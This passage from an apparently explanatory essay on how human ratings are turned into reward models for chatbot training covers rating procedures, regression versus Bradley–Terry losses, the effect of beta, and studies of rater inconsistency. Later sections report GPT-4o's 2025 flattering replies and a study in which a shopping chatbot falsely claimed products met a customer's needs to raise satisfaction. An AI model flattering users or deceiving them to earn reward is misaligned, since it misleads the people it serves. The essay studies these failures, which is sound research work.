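2. She says which answer is better, and whether it is slightly better, better or much better. She can't call them equal. If both are so bad that picking a winner is pointless, she can say that neither is valid. She can also skip the task.
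3. Three to five raters judge each pair. The researchers turn each verdict into a number between −3 and 3, take the three that lie closest together, and round their average to a whole number.
4. The researchers discard the pair if those three verdicts are still far apart (10% of pairs) or if the average rounds to zero (22%).
5. They train a reward model on most of the 7,118 pairs that remain.
6. The reward model scores new answers by a chatbot, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

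The rounding rule removes mild disagreements as well as sharp ones. Suppose two raters find the first answer slightly better and another finds the second slightly better. Their average rounds to zero, so Wang and colleagues leave the pair out of the reward model's training data, because such pairs may add noise. Agreement between raters rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was bound to rise once the researchers had removed the outlying verdicts and the contested pairs.

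### Two ways to fit a reward model

Engineers can fit a reward model to scores of single answers or to comparisons between pairs, and *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes both methods. Raters scored single answers from 1 to 7, based on accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and their own subjective judgement, and also compared the same answers in pairs.

*Regression* uses the scores. Engineers first rescale each rating a so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives a′ = (a − 1)/6. They then adjust the reward model until its own score r for each answer is as close as possible to a′, by minimising

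loss = (r − a′)²

The model's raw output can be any number, so the engineers pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives a result between 0 and 1.

The *Bradley–Terry* method uses the pairs. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect these strengths imperfectly. The gap between two answers' scores determines how often raters will pick one over the other:

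P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

If a rater picked A, the engineers minimise

loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

Here the scores can be any numbers. When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will pick each of them half the time. When one answer's score is 1.1 higher, it predicts that they will pick that answer 75% of the time.

A gap in regression scores reflects how much higher people rated one answer, while a gap in Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently they chose it. If every rater finds answer A barely better than answer B, they all pick A, and a Bradley–Terry model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap. If three-quarters of them find A far better and the rest find A slightly worse, the best-fitting gap is only 1.1.

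Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the same prompts and answers, using RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A regression model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5%. A model that combined the methods scored highest, at 94.1%. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression did much better across many models, though the pairs in its data left out answers that raters couldn't tell apart. These results show that scores can teach a model to rank answers at least as well as pairs can, but not whether the model can tell whether a single answer is good or bad, since the benchmark tests only ranking.

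### Five answers to two prompts

Suppose a rater gives answers A, B and C scores of 6, 5 and 5 on one prompt, and gives D and E scores of 2 and 1 on another. Engineers can use the scores directly or turn them into pairs, since a higher score implies that an answer wins:

| Answer | Rating | Regression target | What the pairs record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.83 | Beats B and C |
| B | 5 | 0.67 | Loses to A |
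| C | 5 | 0.67 | Loses to A |
| D | 2 | 0.17 | Beats E |
| E | 1 | 0 | Loses to D |

Suppose a rater thinks answer A is good and B slightly less good, while D is bad and E even worse. Converted to pairs, these judgements record only that A beat B and D beat E, and each pair contributes the same kind of term to the loss. A Bradley–Terry model could fit both pairs perfectly and still give D a higher score than B.

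The loss doesn't prevent this, because adding the same number to the scores of D and E leaves the gap between them unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value. In practice, the scores may still partly reflect how good an answer is, though the engineers can't count on it. A reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so if answers with invented facts keep losing comparisons, it may give D a low score for containing one.

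Recording how strongly the rater prefers each winner doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues tested versions of the Bradley–Terry loss that give more weight to pairs rated "much better" than to pairs rated "slightly better". In this example, A beats B by one point and D beats E by one point, so both pairs would probably count as "slightly better".

The tie between B and C also disappears. Bansal and colleagues discard pairs that raters call equal, because the usual loss function requires a winner. If B is correct but dull and C is lively but contains a small error, discarding the tie loses the rater's judgment that these differences roughly cancelled out. Engineers could keep ties by counting them as half a win for each answer, which makes the loss smallest when the two scores are equal.

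### A one-point gap after training

Engineers usually train the chatbot to earn high rewards while staying close to the model they started with, because a model that chases reward without limit can drift into strange answers. The number β sets how strongly training holds it back. If the optimisation worked perfectly, the probability of each answer would be

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(r/β)

where π_ref is the probability under the starting model. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes this as tilting the starting model's distribution by the reward. If we divide the formula for A by the formula for B, we get

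new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Regression turns the one-point gap between A and B into a gap of 1/6, or about 0.17. Training then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 28 at β = 0.05. The table assumes that these are the only possible answers and that the starting model gives each answer to a prompt equally often.

| Answer | Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.05 |
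|---|---|---|---|
| A (rated 6) | 33% | 41% | 93% |
| B (rated 5) | 33% | 29% | 3% |
| C (rated 5) | 33% | 29% | 3% |
| D (rated 2) | 50% | 58% | 97% |
| E (rated 1) | 50% | 42% | 3% |

The rater found A slightly better than B, and at the lower β the chatbot almost always gives A. She never said how often it should give A. The engineers decided that frequency when they set β, usually by looking at how well the trained model performs.

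The chatbot also gives D 97% of the time, although the rater thought D was bad. Regression kept that information in the reward model, but it has no effect here because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the result. It would matter if the chatbot could also reply "I don't know" and the reward model gave that reply a middling score, well above D's. Engineers can also use regression scores to look for prompts on which every answer is bad.

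The gap between two answers' Bradley–Terry scores reflects how often raters pick one over the other. If 75% of raters pick A over B, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, then with β = 1 it would give A three times as often as B, matching the raters' choices. At β = 0.5, it would give A nine times as often. At β = 0.05, it would give A about 3.5 billion times as often, although a quarter of the raters chose B.

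A defender of the preference reading can reply that a chatbot should always give A if A is even slightly better. It has to give some answer, and a rater who had to pick the one answer a user would see would presumably pick A every time. This is a good reply when the difference between the answers is real and most users would see it the same way. But one point on this scale is about the size of ordinary disagreement. Bansal and colleagues found that one rater's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. Another rater, or the same one on another day, could easily have put B first. Many prompts also have several good answers that suit different people, and a chatbot that nearly always gives A serves only some of them.

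Real training only approximates the formula, and it can also enlarge small gaps in other ways. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that NVIDIA trained with GRPO, a popular algorithm that has the chatbot write several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Ratings of 6, 5 and 5 become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and so do ratings of 7, 1 and 1. A slightly better answer is therefore reinforced as strongly as a much better one. Some later versions leave out the division for reasons like this.

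### Losses at each stage

Raters, researchers and engineers each affect what is left of a judgement by the end of training:

| Stage | What happens to the rating | Does regression avoid it? | Could another loss function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The rater's wish to give no verdict disappears | No | No |
| Asking | The kind of worth she had in mind disappears | No | No |
| Conversion to pairs | How good or bad both answers are disappears | Yes, in the reward model | Yes, if it uses the scores |
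| Conversion to pairs | Ties disappear | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging | The spread of opinions disappears | No | Yes, if it uses each person's rating |
| Averaging | The occasion disappears | No | Only if someone recorded it |
| Optimisation | The chatbot makes a choice that the rater never made | No | No |

A loss function is a rule for fitting a model to recorded data, so it can't recover what nobody recorded. For example, Wang and colleagues excluded the verdicts of raters who said that neither answer was valid. Those raters had clearly judged both answers to be bad, but their judgment didn't fit the form of a comparison. Researchers could include such verdicts in a regression as two low scores. They can't make a similar correction for a rater who had no view but picked an answer because the form required it, since her choice looks the same in the data as a slight preference.

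Wang and colleagues made raters pick a winner so that they would look harder at small differences instead of declining to choose. Raters often agreed on the winner between answers with the same helpfulness score, so forced choices bring out some real preferences along with some invented ones.

Information about the kind of worth is lost because raters usually have to combine several judgements into one number. Bansal and colleagues' raters had to combine accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and personal judgement. A score of 5 might mean that an answer was accurate but tedious, or charming but slightly wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues' five scales separate some kinds of worth, but a reward model trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better on RewardBench than one trained on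 all five, 93.0% against 92.4%. Engineers who care about the benchmark therefore have a reason to ignore the other four. None of the scales measures whether the rater would want such an answer herself or only admires it.

Averaging can make a divisive answer look like a decent one. If three raters all give answer B a 5, and give answer C scores of 7, 7 and 1, both average 5. A regression model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average, so it will score them the same. Perhaps the third rater noticed that C was dangerous. A model that predicted the whole range of scores could preserve this disagreement, but only if the researchers had kept each rater's score. Averages and Bradley–Terry scores also can't represent a cycle, in which most raters pick A over B, most pick B over C, and most pick C over A. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* points out that no single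 score per answer can fit this pattern.

One person's judgements can also vary between occasions. Suppose a rater picks A over B 90% of the time when she is rested but only 30% of the time after hours of reading distressing material. If half of her judgements come from each state, the data will show that she picks A 60% of the time, which isn't true of her in either state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that datasets typically contain the prompts, answers and verdicts, and often the time of day, but not how long the rater had been working or what she had read before. The effects of mood will mostly cancel out if they push verdicts in random directions, but if many raters work under the same strain, the effects can survive averaging and optimisation can then amplify them. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and proposes tests for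 it, but doesn't report having found such a bias in any chatbot.

Averaging ratings over occasions loses something real if raters form judgements to suit the occasion, as Schwarz thinks, but not if they have stable preferences. Better records of when and how people gave their ratings might help settle which view is correct, but a different loss function wouldn't.

Optimisation goes wrong by adding something to the rating instead of removing something from it. Engineers could choose a larger β, or stop training early, so that the chatbot still gives B fairly often. But they would still be deciding how often it gives each answer, and they can't work that out from scores of 6 and 5. Even a perfect record of the rater's valuation wouldn't settle this, because a valuation need not include any view about what a chatbot should do.

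### Human ratings in 2026

Companies now train their models with much more than human ratings. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace this change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. In 2022 the standard recipe came from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Training on checkable answers has been central since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes a test, without needing anyone's opinion.

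Companies increasingly use rubrics for tasks that a program can't check. A rubric lists what a good answer should do. An AI model grades the answer on each item, and engineers combine the grades into one reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now standard. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which rubrics improved results on a health benchmark by up to 31% compared with rewards based on a rating scale.

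Companies differ in how much human judgement they still use. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it no longer uses reward models that learn a single score from large numbers of human judgements. Instead, its model grades answers itself using rubrics and needs only a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA still relies more on preference data. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model was trained mainly with checkable rewards, and a separate RLHF stage was added to improve how it interacts with people. In the next version, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a final model learns from several specialist models. The conversation specialist was trained mainly through RLHF on newly collected preference data. It handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of the final model's training and 30% in the second.

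In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, but doesn't say how much of the training depends on it. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert guesses that the leading recipes probably still include some human preference data, with a much bigger role for synthetic data.

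Human judgements can also enter training indirectly, through AI graders. NVIDIA trained the grader for Nemotron 3 Nano to predict people's helpfulness scores and rankings. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes rubrics and is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. If raters had to choose between two bad reports, the model learns from that choice too, although no human rates the final chatbot's answers.

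A rubric can keep some of what a single rating loses. It lists the kinds of worth that count, and it allows every answer to a prompt to get a low grade. But engineers still combine the grades into one number, so an accurate, tedious answer may again get the same score as a charming, slightly wrong one. Someone also has to put the merits of a good answer into words. The documentary viewer could not have done that for her film, and the women who explained their taste in posters formed opinions that didn't last.

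The online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book describes preference training as largely about style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Programs and rubrics have replaced much of the human rating where people can say what makes an answer good. The remaining human ratings therefore probably include many that the raters couldn't explain, which makes it harder to know whether those ratings express preferences or spontaneous valuations.

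## What have studies of human feedback found?

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues tested whether raters rank two chatbot answers the same way whether they score each one or say which is better. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote the answers. Mechanical Turk workers and GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, judged them. Both models are now several generations old.

Four workers scored each answer from 1 to 7, and four compared each pair, with the option of calling the two answers equal. For 500 pairs, Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' verdicts for each method and checked whether the scores and the comparisons gave the same result:

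| | Compared: equal | Compared: first better | Compared: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scored: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scored: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. Most disagreements were in the 45% of pairs where one method produced a winner and the other a tie, which can easily happen when a difference is too small to show on a seven-point scale. Both methods picked a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and they picked opposite winners in about 34% of those (14.2% of all pairs), compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

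The table also doesn't show that anyone contradicted herself, because the 13 workers who scored answers were apparently different people from the 13 who compared them. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one worker's comparisons matched the combined verdict of three others who had compared the same answers. They gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Changing the method seems to have reduced agreement about as much as changing the rater. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a combined verdict is less noisy than one person's. If both methods had measured exactly the same thing, we would expect somewhat better agreement in the table.

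The results from GPT-3.5-Turbo are better evidence that the method itself matters, because the same model did both tasks. Its scores and comparisons disagreed in 58% of about 42,000 pairs, and in 38% of the pairs where neither method produced a tie. In another test, raters saw two answers side by side but scored each from 1 to 7. The winners differed from those based on separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of scores used the same scale, so seeing the second answer may have changed how raters judged the first, as the second dictionary did in Hsee's experiment. But the separate scoring wasn't repeated, so we can't tell how much of the difference was ordinary fluctuation.

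Some raters explained their judgements. For one pair of answers, raters who compared the two preferred the one packed with detail and found the other dull, but raters who scored each answer separately marked the detailed one down for being dense and ignoring the instructions. For another pair, density raised the score, while accuracy decided the comparison. Scores were also closer for pairs on which the two methods conflicted than for pairs on which they agreed, so a small change in what raters noticed could have changed the result.

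Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked one. Workers judged the picks against answers by DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When workers compared answers, unselected Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When workers scored answers instead, the gains over unselected answers were 5 points for the score-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

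Bansal and colleagues conclude that models do better when they are evaluated the same way they were trained. The results support this only for models trained on comparisons, which had a clear advantage when people compared answers. When people scored answers instead, the gap was 0.7 points, which is well within chance for 553 prompts.

### AI graders that score and compare

Researchers can give the same AI grader both tasks thousands of times. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had four graders score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The results conflicted in 23% to 37% of cases, including 28% for GPT-4o, again counting a tie on one task and a winner on the other as a conflict. When the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged over the scores each grader was likely to give, the conflict rate fell to between 15% and 29%. Some of the conflicts therefore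 arose because the 5-point scale had too few scores to separate different judgements.

A finer scale doesn't help much if the grader uses few of its values. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 different numbers. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but called only 3.9% of the pairs equal when it compared the answers side by side. In 3,662 pairs, its scores tied but the reference scores supplied with the data differed. When it compared the answers in those pairs directly, it picked the one with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently tell apart many answers that it scored the same.

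Other studies also favour comparison for finding the better of two answers. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used pairs in which one answer made appropriate use of what a chatbot knew about the user and the other did not. Five graders' separate scores tied in 35.9% of pairs, while their comparisons were right 89% of the time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that single scores from 12 graders were unstable and often tied. There is similar evidence about people. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which practising attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality. Their comparisons recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely did. The better answers in that experiment were better in every respect, which is rare among real answers.

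Scoring answers separately still provides information that comparisons leave out. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Nearly three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. The scores were thus a better guide to which prompts had received good answers than to which answer to a given prompt was best.

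Comparisons also pick up differences that are irrelevant to the question. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer that a grader had ranked lower and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores. In another test, both answers followed the formatting instructions perfectly and differed only in style. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of these pairs, while comparisons tied in 2% to 7%, even though the graders could call a tie and were told to judge only the formatting. A method that often produces ties will produce fewer reversals, but the ties in this test were correct.

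*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports the same problem with two small OpenAI models. Their average scores for two sets of answers did not differ significantly, but when comparing answers they still picked winners, and often changed their pick when asked again. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that such inconsistency comes largely from close pairs, which often matter least for the overall ranking. Close pairs may matter more in training, where a reward model can learn from them as easily as from clear ones.

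These results weaken one argument for the valuation reading, which is that people's scores and comparisons conflict because people have valuations and no ranking behind them. AI graders show the same conflict, and a coarse scale and close pairs explain much of it. These two factors could also explain much of the conflict among Bansal's workers. Better evidence would come from people who rate the same thing twice using the same method.

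### The same answer rated again

Converse's respondents often changed sides between interviews. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some feedback on chatbots likewise consists of non-attitudes, and that engineers should find out whether ratings express preferences before working out how to combine them. But they expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

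The researchers looked for inconsistency in two collections of ratings. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and called the ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

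Neither figure is a good measure of how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers. The answers in the other pairs differed at least slightly and may have deserved different ratings. An appendix also lists 43,933 pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, so the rate of inconsistency is also in doubt.

The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. For four of these, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. Going by the appendix's definitions, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as a careful rater should.

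The most convincing part of the study concerns 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave different ratings to exactly the same answer to the same prompt by the same model. The ratings were between 15 and 90 points apart, and 35 points apart on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four kinds:

| Label | Cases | Example | One person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
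| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that just repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share only of these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the ratings differed. We don't know how many other people rated an answer twice and gave it nearly the same score. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

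They also assigned the labels themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, moral questions or creative tasks. They take this pattern as a sign that the labels capture something real. But if they judged preferences about greetings to be implausible, their labels would tend to show this pattern whatever the raters were thinking.

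The person who rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no view of it. She may also have found it charming the first time and tiresome the third, in which case each rating expressed a real valuation. Or she may have first compared it with other greetings and later with useful answers. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings. Someone would have had to ask her at the time to tell them apart.

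In PluriHarms, the researchers considered three of the seven pairs of prompts equivalent, but in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings of such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, people rated the first request 15 points more harmful than the second. Carelessness is unlikely to shift many people's ratings in the same direction, so the wording probably affected how harmful the request seemed.

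The evidence from another of the three pairs is weaker. Both prompts asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security flaws, but only one added "without exploiting them". Ghafouri and colleagues treated this as only a difference in wording, though for a pair of prompts about self-injury they counted the phrase "to avoid them" as a reason to rate one prompt less harmful. So someone who rated the two security prompts differently may have had a good reason. The average ratings were almost identical, at 48 and 49, although 22% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Either the phrase affected people in opposite ways or they were answering somewhat at random.

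### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result doesn't use the 15-point threshold. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random

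An inconsistency score near 1 means that a rater's ratings varied as much within a theme as they did overall. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median score. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and across all raters, inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. The researchers infer that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so including them makes the combined verdicts too lenient.

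One problem is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A person who rates a mild question about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 90 is distinguishing between them, but by this measure she is less consistent than someone who rates both 90.

The scale's upper limit may also explain why consistent raters seem stricter. Suppose a typical person would rate five prompts on one theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A strict rater who sees each as 40 points worse has to give all five 100, because the scale goes no higher. A lenient rater who sees each as 20 points milder gives 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Both apply a steady standard and agree about which prompts are worse. But the strict rater's variance within the theme is zero, so she counts as perfectly consistent, while the lenient rater doesn't. Dividing by the variance of a person's other ratings doesn't fix this, since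 the strict rater may use the rest of the scale for harmless prompts. This effect could produce at least part of the −0.65 correlation even if all raters knew their own views equally well.

The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers don't give the total number of prompts. To get it, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded whether most of them put its harm above the middle of the scale. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the raters and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. If 17 is 18.6% of the total, there were about 91 prompts. If the 18.6% combines both counts, there were about 150, and removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict for only about 11%.

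Removing any half of the raters will change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues could have checked this by removing random halves and counting how many verdicts changed. Without that comparison, their result shows that verdicts on some prompts depend on who is asked, but not that inconsistent raters caused the changes. They also say it remains an open question whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

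### Stable preferences and passing valuations

Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference. It stays the same over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person chooses and fits with her related attitudes. They tested mainly for the first two. An appendix makes the assumption explicit:

P(same answer on both occasions | she has a preference) ≈ 1

If someone's answer changes, they therefore probably had no preference, or the question failed to bring it out. This standard is reasonable for a ranking meant to guide later choices, but under it a real, passing valuation counts as a defect in the data, even if the rating was sincere and accurate when given.

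Ghafouri and colleagues see some value in such ratings, because a constructed preference may be "real in the moment" and tell engineers something about what the rater cares about. If a rater picks one response over another in 75% of contexts, they think engineers can reasonably treat that as a weak preference. But they recommend improving the question or giving unstable answers less weight. This advice suits engineers who want to predict what people will say next week, but following it would lose the information needed by those who want to know how a response struck someone on a particular occasion.

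A rater who gives everything 100 without reading it would pass a consistency test that repeats the same items, even though those ratings express no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee validity, but the case they have in mind is a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

A supplementary survey of 15 people used "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" as two wordings of one question. That is a fair assumption on the preference reading. But on the valuation reading, only the second question calls for a comparison, so a person who understood both might still answer them differently.

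One objection the researchers address is that better statistical models of noise could account for the inconsistency. They reply that different kinds of answer need different remedies, since engineers should discard a non-attitude but rewrite a confusing question. They also argue that ordinary noise wouldn't make inconsistent raters systematically lenient. The ceiling on the scale weakens this second reply but not the first.

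Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, and that inconsistency depends on the content and wording. But a person can pass an attention check and lose interest later. Attention is also most likely to lapse on dull material such as greetings and thanks, where the researchers found most of the non-attitudes.

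Ghafouri and colleagues argue that errors don't all average out over many raters, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that raters share, such as a common reaction to alarming words. They also argue that checking for such problems needn't be expensive. In their example, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job costs another $250. That would be worth spending even if you reject their four categories, because it would show how often people give the same answer twice, which the 44 cases can't show. They think human feedback may matter less as companies train models on checkable answers, but point out that human judgements remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

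### Thumbs-up ratings and a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of its model GPT-4o that it had trained partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users can give any reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added these ratings as an extra reward signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data.

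OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea a user had. OpenAI acknowledged that the chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

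In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback, which had led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a second post on 2 May, it said that each change had looked good individually, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that thumbs data can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither post reports a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

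The episode looks like a case of valuations mistaken for preferences. A user who is anxious about a decision may be glad of a reassuring reply and give it a thumbs-up, without wanting a chatbot that reassures her whatever she proposes. Nor has she said how it should treat other people, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Training used approval of particular replies to change how ChatGPT answered everyone.

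But people's choices didn't reveal the problem either. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs ratings, which of two replies people prefer side by side, and how much they use ChatGPT. The results seemed to show that people liked the new version. If OpenAI had ignored the thumbs and looked only at comparisons and usage, it might well have launched the new version anyway. A defender of the preference reading can say that users could consistently prefer the flattering replies one at a time and a more honest chatbot over the long run, and that they did. OpenAI's remedy, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction, fits this explanation. Neither post includes data on what the same users thought of the replies later, which might have shown whether they had changed their minds or never wanted such a chatbot.

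The only warning before the launch came from expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results from users instead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a launch even when the measurements look good. The testers' valuation was sound, although they couldn't fully explain it. One success doesn't show how reliable such impressions are, because a company has no reason to publish cases where testers felt uneasy and nothing went wrong.

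## Can a model learn from ratings without treating them as preferences?

Engineers can accept that many ratings express no preference and still train models on them. On this defence of current practice, a training target only has to produce better models, whether or not it is anybody's preference. RLHF has helped turn programs that continue text into useful assistants.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the defence in statistical terms. It compares raters to the crowd at an English competition whose 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, when the ox weighed 1,198. Liu and colleagues assume that each rater's verdict is likewise an unbiased guess at how many people would find one answer better. If so, engineers with enough verdicts needn't worry about what any single verdict expresses.

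*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of preference-based training, points out that raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than report what they would want as users. A model can then learn the standard from their ratings. For example, a rater who doesn't want to read an explanation can still help a model learn what makes it clear.

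One answer to this defence is that the ratings become something like preferences in the trained model. Training disposes the model to give whichever answer scores higher, and a ranking that guides choices in this way works like a preference, whatever the rater had in mind. If people gave high ratings to replies that pleased them, the model will tend to please people. Misreading the ratings doesn't change the numbers, but it affects what engineers ask raters, how hard they optimise and what they check afterwards.

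In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how learning from ratings can go wrong. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using an AI model that played the customers and rated the service as soon as each conversation ended. As training went on, the customers' satisfaction rose but their purchases got worse. One chatbot learned to say that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did.

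The defence works best when raters' errors cancel out and someone can check the result without using more ratings. But errors may not cancel. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if raters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, a Bradley–Terry model can learn the reverse of the true ranking. Checking a chatbot is also harder than weighing the ox, because "better" often just means that other people or AI graders rate it more highly. In Liang's experiment, anyone who had looked only at satisfaction would have thought training was going well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept training on a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or correctness against length.

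The answer to the defence has limits too, because the ratings don't fully determine what a model will pursue. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith observe that training on a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A model taught always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person, whether or not any rater wanted that.

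### Giving unstable answers less weight

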